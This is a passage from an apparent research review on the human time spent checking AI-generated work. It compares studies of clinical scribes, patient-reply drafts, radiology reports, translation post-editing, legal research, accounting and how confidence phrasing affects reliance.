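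Many of these failures concerned allergies and medication. Two of the products wrote physical examinations into the notes of telephone consultations. In one case a clinician retracted a treatment aloud, but the notes recorded it as given. Invented identities and dates would be rarer in a real clinic, where the record supplies the patient's name and the date, and excluding them lowers the share to 24.8%. A physician on the team, who did not know which candidates had survived, upheld 20 of 21 sampled findings, and an outside clinician upheld all 12 in another sample.

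The measured error rate depends heavily on how strict the reviewer is. Fox and colleagues re-reviewed a fifth of the notes with the same model and evidence but a lenient instruction, and the share of candidate errors the model confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contain an error, depending on the standard. A hospital would learn very little from comparing two vendors' error rates unless the same reviewers had counted both using the same standard.

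It is much less clear whether clinicians find these errors. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey that included 141 British general practitioners who use scribes, 44% said they found errors in 10% to 30% of their notes. About 41% corrected nearly all their notes, while 16% corrected a tenth of them or fewer. In comparison, 43.4% of the British primary-care notes that Fox and colleagues tested had a confirmed error. The doctors who corrected the fewest notes may be missing errors, or they may be leaving errors they consider harmless, since about half of the users thought the errors they saw were minor or insignificant.

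Notes are also hard to check. An analyst can check figures against a filing, but the source for a visit note is a conversation, and replaying a ten-minute conversation takes ten minutes. In practice, the doctor compares the draft with memory. That should work well for catching a wrong dose and badly for catching an omission, because nothing in the draft points to the missing fact. Omissions made up 23.1% of the errors Fox and colleagues confirmed, and 54% to 86% of errors in the human audits they cite. Official guidance on scribes nevertheless treats the clinician's check as the central safeguard, according to *Regulating the drafting fiction*.

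An audit could determine how thorough the checks are by comparing each visit's transcript, unedited draft and signed note. Researchers at St Vincent's Hospital Melbourne collected all three for *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*. An error in both the draft and the signed note is an escaped defect, regardless of what the log recorded about editing.

### Replies to patients

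Some health record systems now show doctors an AI-drafted reply next to each message a patient sends through the online portal. Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, studied one of the earliest versions at UC San Diego Health in 2023. They randomly assigned 52 volunteers to get the drafts immediately or three weeks later, and compared them with 70 colleagues who never got them. They used the system's log to measure reading time, from when a physician selected a message to when they began a reply, and writing time, from then until they sent it.

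Reading took 21.8% longer with the drafts (confidence interval from 5.2% to 41.0%). Writing took 5.9% less time, which could have been chance, and replies were 17.9% longer. For the physicians who started immediately, median reading time rose only from 26 to 31 seconds. But the typical reply took only about a minute to write, so the drafts could save little time.

Separating reading time from writing time doesn't isolate checking. A physician who clicks "Start with Draft" may then check the draft line by line, and the log counts that as writing. In one example, a draft suggested considering an X-ray or physical therapy for a patient's elbow pain. The physician kept the first sentence and rewrote the rest to ask for an examination first, finding and fixing the fault in the same few seconds.

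The Dutch study breaks the time down in more detail. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues analysed 919 replies that 100 clinicians sent between March and June 2024, with drafts from GPT-4. The table gives median times, so reading and writing don't add up to the totals.

| How the clinician replied | Replies | Reading | Writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Started from a blank page | 390 | 34 s | 88 s | 157 s |
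| Started from the draft and kept at least 10% of it | 227 | 53 s | 74 s | 153 s |
| Started from the draft and kept less than 10% | 302 | 54 s | 100 s | 171 s |

Using a draft cut 14 seconds from the writing and added 19 seconds to the reading, so the total time was about the same. Replies took longest when clinicians started from a draft and then discarded most of it, which they did more often than they kept it. The replies may not be comparable, because clinicians chose how to answer each message and may have started from drafts for the harder ones. They also saw the draft before choosing, so even the replies written from scratch include some time spent looking at it. Replies that kept the draft were about 60% longer (54 words against 34), so clinicians sent more text in about the same time, though patients may or may not want the extra text.

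Other pilots had similar results. According to Physician's Weekly, the 162 clinicians in the pilot described in *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) used an average of 20% of the drafts, and their reading and writing times did not change. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI replies from 2023 to 2025. It found that time savings were inconsistent and the replies almost always needed editing, but many clinicians still felt less burdened.

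Better drafts might change this. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that Dartmouth researchers analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care physicians and trained AI systems to write more like the physicians. Timothy Burdick, one of the team, told Today's Hospitalist that someone who has to edit 75% of a message may spend more time than if they wrote it from scratch, which fits the bottom row of the table. The same article says the system could save physicians an hour or two a day. That seems too high, since Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues cite an estimate that clinicians spend 50 minutes a day on their inbox in total.

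The best test of whether doctors check these drafts properly is a simulation in which 20 primary care physicians used AI drafts to answer 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained a planted factual error or potentially harmful omission. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to deal adequately with each error, and that they sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. According to Medical Economics, all but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error.

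Editing is also a poor sign of checking. Of the 20 physicians, 13 to 15 let a given error through and seven to nine sent the draft untouched, so between four and eight changed the draft but left the error in. A log would count them as having reviewed it. Of the participants, 80% agreed that the drafts reduced their mental workload and 75% considered them safe. The patients were fictitious, and physicians might be more careful with people they know. But nearly a quarter of the drafts were faulty, and if errors are rarer in real inboxes, physicians may be even less likely to notice them, as Feigh's comparison with airport screening suggests.

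### Radiology reports

A radiologist checking a drafted report has the image on the screen, which is much easier to consult than a conversation that has already ended. This may be why time savings are easier to find in radiology. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a systematic review, describes a study in which AI drafts of chest X-ray reports cut reading time from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds. The radiologists' detection of a widened mediastinum (the space between the lungs) also rose from 84.3% to 90.8%. The study's corresponding author worked for the developer of the AI model, so independent researchers should repeat the study before hospitals rely on the figures.

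In another study in the same review, an AI tool that marks abnormalities but doesn't draft reports cut the average reading time for 18,680 chest X-rays from 14.8 to 13.3 seconds. The whole reduction came from X-rays on which the AI found nothing, where reading time fell from 13.1 to 10.8 seconds. On X-rays with findings, the time was about the same (18.4 and 18.6 seconds). A radiologist who speeds up when the AI reports nothing has less chance to notice something the AI missed. The average reading time can't show whether that happened, so researchers would have to count missed findings separately on the X-rays that the AI had passed as normal.

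*Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* summarises a large comparison in which readers identified missed findings in 18.5% of their ratings of AI-only chest X-ray reports and 17.8% of their ratings of radiologists' reports. They accepted 70.5% of the AI reports and 73.3% of the radiologists'. If the AI and the radiologist miss different things, a radiologist who looks properly at the image as well as the draft should do better than either alone. One who only edits the draft will miss roughly as much as the AI does.

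AI has also saved time on more complex scans. In *AI-Assisted Brain Tumor MRI Reporting and Treatment-Planning Segmentation*, a neuroradiologist with 25 years' experience took a total of 42.9 minutes to report on 30 cases without AI and 27.9 minutes with it. The time with AI includes checking, but the paper doesn't report checking time separately. The results come from a single reader and a small set of cases.

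A hospital's net time saving may also depend on the person who reviews the report next. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* compared junior radiologists who edited AI drafts with juniors who wrote their own reports. Quality scores were somewhat higher with the AI drafts (4.36 against 4.12). A senior radiologist then reviewed and revised every report from both groups before it went out. Better reports from the juniors could shorten the senior's review, and a measurement that stopped when the junior finished would miss that saving.

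### Summaries of a patient's record

Doctors often have to learn a patient's history from years of notes, which AI can summarise. Chin and colleagues tested the summary tool built into Epic's record software in a 90-day randomised trial with 284 outpatient clinicians in early 2026. Yesil Science's *Clinicians reject AI tool despite lower burnout* (2026) reports that the tool saved 1.2 seconds per charting encounter, but task load fell by 27.4 points on a 400-point scale and burnout scores fell slightly.

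The clinicians interacted with only 14.2% of the 74,474 summaries that the system generated, and the rate fell from 21.5% in the first month to 10.5% in the third. Even if all the time saved came from the summaries they used, it would be only about eight seconds per summary. More than half of the users (57.1%) raised concerns about inaccurate information or other limitations. Yesil Science concludes that doctors have to double-check every summary, but the reported results don't include any checking time. A tool that people stop using can also save little time for reasons other than checking, such as summaries that leave out what a specialist needs.

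Hospital doctors also write a discharge summary when a patient goes home. Stanford (2026) describes a pilot of AI-drafted summaries in which physicians reported less burnout but saved less time than they thought. More than 65% believed the drafts saved time, and nearly a third estimated more than 15 minutes per summary, according to TechTarget. The logs showed an average saving of 2.9 minutes, which could have been due to chance. Before the pilot, the logged time for a typical summary was under 11 minutes, so a saving of 15 was impossible by that measure. The physicians may have misjudged the time, as METR's developers did. They may also have been counting time spent reading old notes, which the logs recorded under another activity.

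Scout, a tool that Duke University's health system built for the same kind of searching, produced the clearest time saving in this field. It uses AI to answer questions about a patient's record and links each claim to the passage it came from. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout* (Gao, Balu and colleagues, 2026), twenty clinicians and other staff each completed ten realistic tasks, such as preparing a case for a cancer meeting, for patients they did not know. They did five with Scout and five with the record alone, in random order. The researchers asked them to verify their work on the Scout tasks, either through the links or in the record itself.

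The average task took 9.67 minutes without Scout and 6.03 minutes with it, including prompting, waiting and checking. Senior physicians scored the finished work without knowing how participants had produced it. Accuracy and relevance were no worse with Scout by the standard the researchers had set in advance, and completeness was 0.84 points higher on a ten-point scale. Because accuracy was no worse, skipped checks are an unlikely explanation for the time saved, but the researchers didn't plant errors to test whether participants would catch them. The tasks were short and the trial was small, with two to six people for each specialty.

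On 100-point scales, participants rated mental demand 16.6 points lower and effort 18.0 points lower with Scout than with the record alone. Their frustration didn't change significantly. They thought they had performed slightly worse with Scout, although the blinded scores don't support that. Gao and colleagues suggest that people feel more familiar with information they find themselves, and that checking itself takes mental effort even when the source is one click away.

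They also tried to automate part of the checking by having an AI judge compare Scout's claims with the patients' records. For five patients, the researchers checked all 187 claims by hand as well. The judge had passed 170 claims, all of which were supported, and flagged 17. Of those 17, 11 were also supported, two were correct but lacked a citation, and four were wrong. Someone who trusted the judge would have examined only the 17 flagged claims and found all four errors, along with 13 false alarms. Five patients are far too few to establish that the judge rarely misses errors, and checking the claims in a summary can't show which facts the summary left out.

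## Law, finance, translation and other document work

Health record software misses part of the time doctors spend reading a draft. Translation researchers faced the same difficulty long before chatbots, because some translators were already correcting machine output in the 1980s. This work, called *post-editing*, involves comparing the machine's version with the original and correcting it until it is good enough to deliver, so post-editing time includes both checking and repair. Lawyers, accountants and people who write research reviews now do similar work, but researchers have timed them much less often.

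### Time, keystrokes and mental effort

In 2001 the researcher Hans Krings split the effort of post-editing into three parts, which *Eye-Tracking as a Measure of Cognitive Effort for Post-Editing of Machine Translation* describes:

- *Temporal effort* is the time a text takes, usually given as words per hour.
- *Technical effort* is the deleting, inserting and reordering of words.
- *Cognitive effort* is the thinking that goes into finding a fault and deciding how to fix it.

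The time, typing and mental effort needed to correct a translation can differ widely within one text. Suppose the machine translates "the drug did not reduce mortality" and drops the "not". Restoring it takes four keystrokes, but the translator has to compare the whole sentence with the original to find the error. Rewording a clumsy but accurate paragraph may take 200 keystrokes and little thought. A correct sentence needs no keystrokes, but somebody still has to read it.

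Translation researchers have used keystroke loggers since the mid-1990s and eye trackers since about 2005, according to *Models of the Translation Process and the Free Energy Principle*. A keystroke logger records the time of every key press, and researchers treat long pauses as a sign of hard thinking. An eye tracker records *fixations*, the moments when the reader's eyes rest on one spot. More and longer fixations suggest more mental effort. Krings had asked translators to think aloud, which disturbed the work he was measuring. They processed text about 30% faster when they kept quiet.

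The human-targeted translation edit rate (HTER) measures technical effort without any recording. It counts the fewest edits needed to turn the machine's text into the corrected one. It leaves out reading and anything the translator typed and then deleted.

Unlike the other two measures, eye tracking can show what a checker looked at. In one comparison cited in the eye-tracking chapter, translators paid far less attention to the original text when post-editing than when translating from scratch, particularly with specialised texts. This is risky because a translation that drops a "not" still reads fluently, and a checker can see the error only by looking at the original.

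It remains unclear whether post-editing takes more mental effort than translating. *Association Between Machine Translation Post-Editing and Post-Editors’ Cognition* (Wang, Xie and Zhang, 2026) pooled 19 eye-tracking studies with 492 participants and reported a correlation of 0.474 between post-editing and mental engagement. But the method kept only the size of many results and not their direction, so a study in which post-editing lowered effort could count the same as one in which it raised effort.

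### Few edits can still take a long time

The largest body of timing data comes from a translation company. *Is post-editing really faster than human translation?* (Terribile, 2023) analysed 90 million words that 879 linguists translated or post-edited between January 2019 and June 2021. Post-editing was usually but not always faster than translating by hand, and speed varied a great deal. The amount of editing did not correlate strongly with speed. Some agencies nevertheless base translators' pay on the amount of editing, which penalises anyone who reads carefully and finds little to change.

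The company's software deleted every period of inactivity longer than two minutes, so five minutes spent looking up a technical term would be recorded as no time. A second linguist also revised every text, whether a person or a machine had drafted it, so some of the checking already took place before the company used machine drafts.

Older experiments show how much the gain depends on the language and the system. In *Post-editing Productivity with Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a small sample of translators working on banking and finance texts produced 60% more words per hour from German into French when they edited machine translations, but only 9% more into Italian. *DivEMT* (2022) timed 18 professionals on the same 413 sentences in six target languages. Both machine translation systems it tested saved time, but one saved significantly more than the other.

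The same pattern appears with large language models. In *Extending CREAMT* (Castaldo, Castilho and colleagues, 2025), four professional literary translators worked from English into Italian on excerpts from Margaret Atwood's novel *Oryx and Crake*. Each corrected drafts from three models and translated another part from scratch.

| Starting point | Editing time, all four translators | Edit rate (HTER) |
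|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 draft | 64 min | 54 |
| Draft from a small Mistral model trained on fiction | 87 min | 71 |
| No draft | 116 min | not comparable |
| GPT-3.5 draft | 120 min | 52 |

The GPT-3.5 drafts needed the fewest edits but took the longest, slightly longer than translating from scratch. The researchers suggest that the faults in these drafts were harder to correct, but with four translators the difference could also be chance. The timing software let people read the texts before the clock started, so every row leaves out some of the checking time.

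Saving time this way may also lower quality. Castaldo and colleagues scored the GPT-4 versions about as high for creativity as the human ones. But in *Creativity Bias*, Gerrits, van Noord and Guerberof Arenas (2026) report that human translations were significantly more creative than post-edited GPT-4o drafts in their sample of poems, short stories and thrillers, though the passages were only about 150 words long.

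### Tools that help translators check

Error highlighting should shorten checking, and *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 42 professional translators, 24 of whom did the main task. Some saw plain machine translations, and others saw the same text with likely errors marked. The researchers had planted 13 serious errors, such as a changed number or a reversed statement.

No kind of highlighting made translators consistently faster, even when it marked passages that other professionals had agreed to change. Yet translators with highlights corrected 16% to 20% more of the planted errors. Most of them said the highlights had not helped them find anything they would otherwise have missed, and some found the highlights distracting. A buyer who considered only speed, or only users' opinions, would have rejected a tool that reduced the number of errors left in the text.

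A chatbot's advice gives the translator another text to judge. In *Measuring translation trainees' effort in AI-assisted post-editing*, Yao, Han and Li (2025) gave 26 postgraduate students suggestions and reasoning from GPT-4 on half of their tasks. With this advice, the students took about as long, edited more, and showed no consistent change in mental effort. In a later study, *Assistance or Distraction?* (2026), the same researchers found lower mental load overall but more effort at the points where the translator had to decide.

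How people check a text also depends on who they think wrote it. In *Human or machine?*, Cao and Zhou (2026) gave 60 master's students translations, some of them mislabeled as human or AI work. Students revised a translation more and trusted it less when they thought AI had written it, even when the quality was equal.

Linguistic training doesn't guarantee a good check. In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026), a study of specialised texts, translators left 131 of 358 machine errors untouched (37%), while experts in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with language, left 68 of 353 (19%). The experts also spoiled slightly more passages that had been correct, 33 to the translators' 26. Knowledge of the subject probably explains much of the difference. In *Meaning-Making Process and Error Dynamics in ChatGPT-Mediated Translation*, Mihalache and Varela Salinas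 (2026) sorted the errors in an economics text that 20 translation students had post-edited and found that terminology was the riskiest category.

### Why lawyers have to trace every citation

A translator has the original beside the draft, but a lawyer checking an AI-written brief has to find the originals one at a time. Suppose the brief cites a court decision, quotes two lines from it and says it requires landlords to give thirty days' notice. The lawyer has to make several checks, because the draft can pass any one of them and fail the next. The lawyer looks up the decision to confirm that it exists, searches it for the quoted words, and reads the surrounding passage in case the court was summarising the losing side's argument. The lawyer also checks that no later court has overruled the decision.

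In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca* after they filed a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and accepted its answer that it was, which shows why a check has to use a source outside the model.

Legal research tools that retrieve real documents reduce this problem but don't remove it. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on more than 200 legal questions. Between 17% and 33% of the answers contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim. The products have changed since then, but a citation to a real decision that doesn't support the point is still the slowest error to find, because the lawyer must read the decision.

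### Does checking cancel the gain in law?

Joshua Yuvaraj (2025) argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* that the more efficient AI makes legal work, the more its output needs manual verification, because lawyers owe duties to the court and the client that they can't hand to a machine. Yuvaraj concludes that the net value of AI to lawyers is often negligible.

In a hypothetical example, a lawyer spends two hours finding relevant decisions, two reading twelve of them and two writing a memo. If an AI system drafts the memo after ten minutes of prompting, the lawyer still spends two hours reading the twelve decisions and half an hour replacing two bad ones. The total is 2 hours 40 minutes, less than half the original six hours. Reading the decisions doesn't add work, since a careful lawyer would have read them anyway.

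But the draft may also have left out the one decision that matters. If the lawyer repeats the two-hour search to check, the total rises to 4 hours 40 minutes and the saving falls from 56% to 22%. Yuvaraj's conclusion is persuasive for work in which a lawyer has to rule out omissions, but much less so for a letter or contract clause based on documents the lawyer already has.

Controlled studies have found net time savings, though among students, not practising lawyers. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2023), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, randomly assigned 60 law students to do four legal tasks with or without GPT-4. The students with GPT-4 were consistently much faster, but their work was only slightly and inconsistently better.

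*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial with 127 law students and six tasks, in which students used OpenAI's o1-preview, a legal research tool called Vincent AI, or no AI. In five of the six tasks, productivity rose by 34% to 140% with o1-preview and by 38% to 115% with Vincent. The researchers measured productivity as quality per minute, so these gains reflect better work as well as faster work and can't be read as time savings. Students using o1-preview handed in some invented material, while those using Vincent handed in about as much as students without AI. A tool that retrieves documents may therefore leave the user with fewer false citations to find.

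Neither trial timed the checking separately. The students did not sign anything that went to a judge, and a lawyer who could lose their licence would presumably spend longer checking.

### What lawyers owe and what they may charge

In Formal Opinion 512 (July 2024), the American Bar Association's ethics committee explained how lawyers' existing duties apply to generative AI. The opinion is advisory, since each state makes its own binding rules. Under the opinion, lawyers must verify AI output, but the amount of checking required depends on the tool and the task. If a lawyer has tested a tool on some of a client's contracts and found its summaries accurate, the lawyer need not reread every contract in the set. Lawyers have less room to skip checks on court filings, because a lawyer who signs a filing vouches for its contents. In June 2025, the High Court in England held in *Ayinde* that lawyers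 who research with AI have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them.

Under the same American opinion, a lawyer who bills by the hour may charge only for time worked. If entering the facts into the tool takes 15 minutes, the lawyer may bill for those 15 minutes and for the time spent reviewing the draft, but not for the hours the tool saved. A flat fee may become unreasonable if AI makes the work much quicker. Lawyers generally may not charge a client for learning to use the tool.

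Lawyers who charge by the hour can bill for checking AI output, which gives them a reason to record it that most office workers lack. Law firms may hold better records of checking time than any survey has collected, provided their timesheets list it separately from drafting. Hourly billing also has a drawback for clients, because a firm loses income when AI shortens the drafting but not when the review runs long.

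### From data entry to review in accounting

Accountants who use AI appear to spend less time entering data and more time reviewing. In *Human + AI in Accounting* (2025), Jung Ho Choi and Chloe Xie combined a survey of 277 accountants with records from 79 small and mid-sized firms. The share of time spent on routine data entry was about 8.5 percentage points lower among accountants who used AI, or about three and a half hours of a 40-hour week. They spent more time on work such as talking to clients and quality assurance. Firms using AI also closed their monthly accounts 7.5 days sooner.

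This is evidence that time shifted to other tasks, but it doesn't measure checking time, because quality assurance was only one of those tasks. Firms chose whether to adopt AI, so well-run firms may have adopted it first. Even so, the shift is much smaller than the Sage survey's doubtful figure of 12.9 hours of checking a week.

Accountants can quickly find wrong amounts by comparing the ledger with the bank statement, a mechanical check that legal research lacks. The comparison doesn't reveal a payment entered under the wrong type of expense, because the totals still agree, so somebody who knows the business has to notice it.

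### Research reviews

A systematic review collects all the studies on a question. Reviewers first screen records for relevance, then extract data from the studies they keep. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), people spent 1,628 minutes screening, or 1.44 minutes for each of roughly 1,130 records. GPT-5.4 needed about 52 minutes when given all the records at once and about 142 minutes when given ten at a time.

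One number can't meaningfully be subtracted from the other, because the model's minutes are processing time, which the paper warns does not measure human labor. Nobody timed a person checking the model's decisions, either. That check could be slow, because the worst error is rejecting a relevant study, and a reviewer has to go back through the rejected studies to find it.

Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025) timed data extraction, including human checking, in *Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Data Extraction With a Large Language Model*. Within six ongoing reviews, one team extracted data by hand while another had versions of Claude extract the data and a person verify them. Verified AI extraction saved a median of 41 minutes per study and was slightly more accurate, at 91.0% against 89.0%. In a comparison of 63 studies, missed items were the most common error, so the people checking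 had the same trouble with omissions as doctors have with visit notes.

### Damaged medical devices

Sigloch and Benzmüller (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains*, timed review separately from the rest of the work. They built a system for a German engineer who writes legally binding reports on damaged medical devices for insurers and courts. The engineer wrote three reports with the system and three without it. With the system, writing time fell by 50% and document research time by 33%, but final review took twice as long. Total time fell by 30%.

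Given these percentages, review cannot have taken more than about 13% of the original time, or the total would not have fallen by 30%. For example, a ten-hour report might have taken six hours of writing, three of research and one of review. With the system, these would become three, two and two hours, for a total of seven. Review would then take up 29% of the job instead of 10%, so measuring only review hours would make the system look worse even though the total time fell.

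The engineer's review took longer even though software had already checked the text. The software compared dates, serial numbers and other fixed details with the case file. In tests, it caught 83% of invented details of this kind, 72% of invented statements and 65% of omitted statements. The evaluation did not count errors in the finished reports or examine whether the engineer trusted the system too much. It covered one expert, six reports and a small model that ran on the engineer's own hardware because the files were confidential.

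### Study materials for a university course

At a British university, a teaching assistant checked AI-generated podcasts, question lists and study guides for first-year economics students. *Verified, not generated* reports that each weekly set took about 30 minutes to produce and check, or 2.5 hours over five weeks, and that most of this time went to checking. The assistant compared definitions with the lecture slides, checked that the course documents supported the quiz answers, and regenerated weak sections. The podcast lasted ten minutes, so listening to it once would have taken a third of the time.

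The 30 minutes is the assistant's own estimate, and there is no figure for net time saved because nobody had made such materials by hand. The case still shows that one person's checking can serve many others. The 2.5 hours came to 1.8 minutes for each of the 85 students, and would be half a minute each with 300. If the course had released the materials unchecked, every student would have had to judge them alone, and the weakest students would have been least able to do so.

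### Comparing the fields

The table lists the main measured results so far. It gives the date of the fieldwork where the researchers report it, and the date of publication otherwise.

| Work | Method | Date | Checking time | Net effect on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office tasks in 44 occupations (Patwardhan and colleagues) | Calculation from graders' times | 2025 | 109 min per task | 11% less with GPT-5 |
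| Programming (Becker and colleagues) | Randomized trial, screen recordings | Early 2025 | About 9% of task time, with cleanup | 19% more |
| Visit notes (*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*) | Randomized trial, software logs | From November 2024 | Not separated | 9.5% less with one product, no clear change with the other |
| Replies to patients (Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues) | Software logs, no random assignment | March to June 2024 | 19 seconds more reading | About the same |
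| Searching patient records (Gao and colleagues) | Randomized trial, 20 staff | 2026 | Included, not separated | 38% less |
| Literary translation (Castaldo and colleagues) | Editing logs, four translators | 2025 | Partly excluded | 44% less with GPT-4, 4% more with GPT-3.5 |
| Legal tasks (Schwarcz and colleagues) | Randomized trial, law students | 2025 | Not separated | More quality per minute in five of six tasks |
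| Accounting (Choi and Xie) | Survey and company records | 2025 | Not separated | 8.5% of time moved away from data entry |
| Data extraction (Gartlehner and colleagues) | Parallel teams in six reviews | 2025 | Included, not separated | 41 min less per study |
| Device damage reports (Sigloch and Benzmüller) | Six timed reports, one expert | 2026 | Final review doubled | 30% less |
| Study materials (*Verified, not generated*) | One checker's estimate | 2024–25 | Most of 30 min per weekly set | Unknown |

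The table gives little support to one possible explanation for these differences, that checking takes less time where a test can run automatically. Programmers have the best automatic tests of any group here, and theirs is the only row with a clear slowdown. Most of those developers said they read every line of AI code. The engineer's review also doubled despite the software check. An automatic test saves reading time only when people rely on it enough to stop reading, as Meta did with its low-risk code changes.

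Having the source at hand explains more of the difference in time saved. Clinicians saved 38% of their time when each claim in an answer linked to a passage in the patient's record, but much less on visit notes, whose source is a conversation that has ended. The people checking study materials and extracted data also worked from a known set of documents. But translators always have the source beside the draft, and their results range from large savings to a small loss. A nearby source makes a quick check possible, but it doesn't reduce the time needed to repair a bad draft.

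The consequences of an error should also affect review time, as they do in Lijo's model. The engineer, whose reports bind courts and insurers, did spend longer on review. But none of these studies varied the consequences of an error while keeping the task the same, so the table can't separate their effect from that of other differences between a damage report and a podcast.

Expertise speeds up both checking AI output and doing the work by hand, so the time saved depends on the difference between the two. That difference was probably small for the developers in the programming trial, who knew their projects well. The clinicians who searched records did not know the patients, so searching by hand was slow, but their medical training still let them judge the answers. AI may therefore save the most time for experts working on unfamiliar material.

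Task length and draft quality explain some of the remaining differences. Short replies to patients leave little time to save, whereas extracting data from a study by hand takes long enough to allow a 41-minute saving. Castaldo and colleagues used the same four translators and the same novel throughout, and changing the model turned a 4% loss of time into a 44% saving. The programming slowdown and the lack of time saved on patient replies were both measured with models from 2024 and early 2025, so neither is a good estimate of what those fields would save with the systems of late 2026.

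## How the wording of an answer changes the checking

A finance director who asks two AI systems for a company's net income might get the same wrong figure from both. One answers "Net income was $412 million" and adds a paragraph of explanation and a link. The other answers "I'm not sure, but it may have been $412 million." The director will probably check the second answer and may well copy the first into a report. Few readers know how often a system errs, so they estimate it from the phrasing, the length, the sources and any stated confidence. That estimate affects how much they check, and therefore how many errors they miss.

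A short checking time is hard to interpret. Someone who checks a draft in two minutes instead of ten may have a better draft, a quicker way to reach the source, or too much trust in the system. Only counting the errors left in the finished work can reveal over-trust.

People's own accounts suggest that polished writing hides errors. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, in December 2024 and January 2025. About two-thirds of the chatbot users had noticed false statements, and 58% of those named poor content as the main sign. That sign would be missing from a well-written answer that contained a false statement. Respondents also said the stakes mattered. One trusted an answer completely if a mistake didn't matter, but only "70-80%" if it had to be correct.

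Experiments can test this better than surveys, but many don't observe checking at all. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, sorts studies by whether they measured skepticism, verification or reliance. Researchers usually infer reliance from whether the participant's final answer matches the AI's. A match with a wrong answer shows that an error got through, but this measure doesn't show how much the participant checked, because someone who rejects an answer on a hunch gets the same score as someone who reads three sources first.

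### Expressions of doubt and certainty

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) first put 284 multiple-choice questions to nine models from the GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude families between June and November 2023. Without special instructions, the models included a phrase of certainty or doubt in only about 5% of their answers. When the researchers asked for such phrases, the models expressed certainty more often than doubt, and 47% of the answers with a phrase of certainty were wrong. Of the answers with a phrase of doubt, 68% were wrong, so those phrases were somewhat informative.

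The researchers then showed 25 online participants trivia questions about capital cities, with the opening words of a reply from an imaginary assistant called Marvin. Participants saw "I'm certain it's" or "I think it's" but not the answer, and chose between relying on Marvin and looking up the answer later. They relied on Marvin nearly 90% of the time after a confident opening, and chose to look it up about 90% of the time after a doubtful one. A plain opening, such as "The answer is", had almost the same effect as a confident one. These models wrote most of their answers in this plain style, which came across as certainty.

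The experiment measured whether people intended to look things up, but nobody actually did. Choosing "look it up" took one click, while looking something up at work takes minutes, so the 90% is probably too high for an office.

In a scored game of 50 questions, new groups of 25 found out after each question whether they had chosen well. Relying on a correct answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking it up earned nothing. When Marvin's phrases always matched the facts, participants chose well 97% of the time. Another group got five wrong answers with confident phrases during the first 20 questions. They chose well 76% of the time in those 20 and 86% in the remaining 30, when the phrases were reliable. A group that got five correct answers with doubtful phrases recovered to 98%. False confidence may therefore harm people's choices for longer than excessive doubt,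 though the groups were small. Most offices also lack the feedback that let participants learn.

The way companies train chatbots may discourage them from expressing doubt. Zhou and colleagues examined a *reward model*, software that learns which answers human raters prefer and scores a chatbot's answers during training. The reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, confident ones 0.82 and doubtful ones −1.86. These are old models, and newer ones may express doubt more often, but raters who dislike hesitant answers would still push developers to make chatbots express less doubt.

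*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger, preregistered experiment on doubtful phrasing, in which 404 participants answered medical questions. Participants accepted fewer wrong answers and got more questions right when the AI's answers began "I'm not sure, but". Impersonal wording of the same doubt had a weaker effect. The researchers inferred reliance from agreement, so the result shows that the phrase made people more willing to reject an answer, but not that they checked it.

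### Explanations and sources

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) noted in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that people in that kind of experiment had rarely clicked on source links. Their study logged these clicks and the time participants spent on each question. With help from an imaginary system called Theta, 308 adults in the United States answered eight questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Theta was right half the time, though participants didn't know this. Its answers came with or without an explanation, and with or without three source links. Participants could open the links but had agreed not to search elsewhere.

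The last column of the table, calculated from the researchers' figures, estimates how many questions participants would have got right if Theta had been right 90% of the time and participants had behaved the same way.

| What Theta's answer contained | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Time spent when wrong | Participants right, if Theta were 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 53 s | 62.7% |
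| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 63 s | 72.1% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 83 s | 69.2% |
| All three | 79.9% | 76.9% | 86 s | 74.2% |

When answers came without explanations or sources, participants accepted wrong ones more often than right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong unaided. Explanations made participants accept both right and wrong answers more often. Sources made them accept right answers more often and wrong answers less often, and added half a minute to the time they spent when Theta was wrong.

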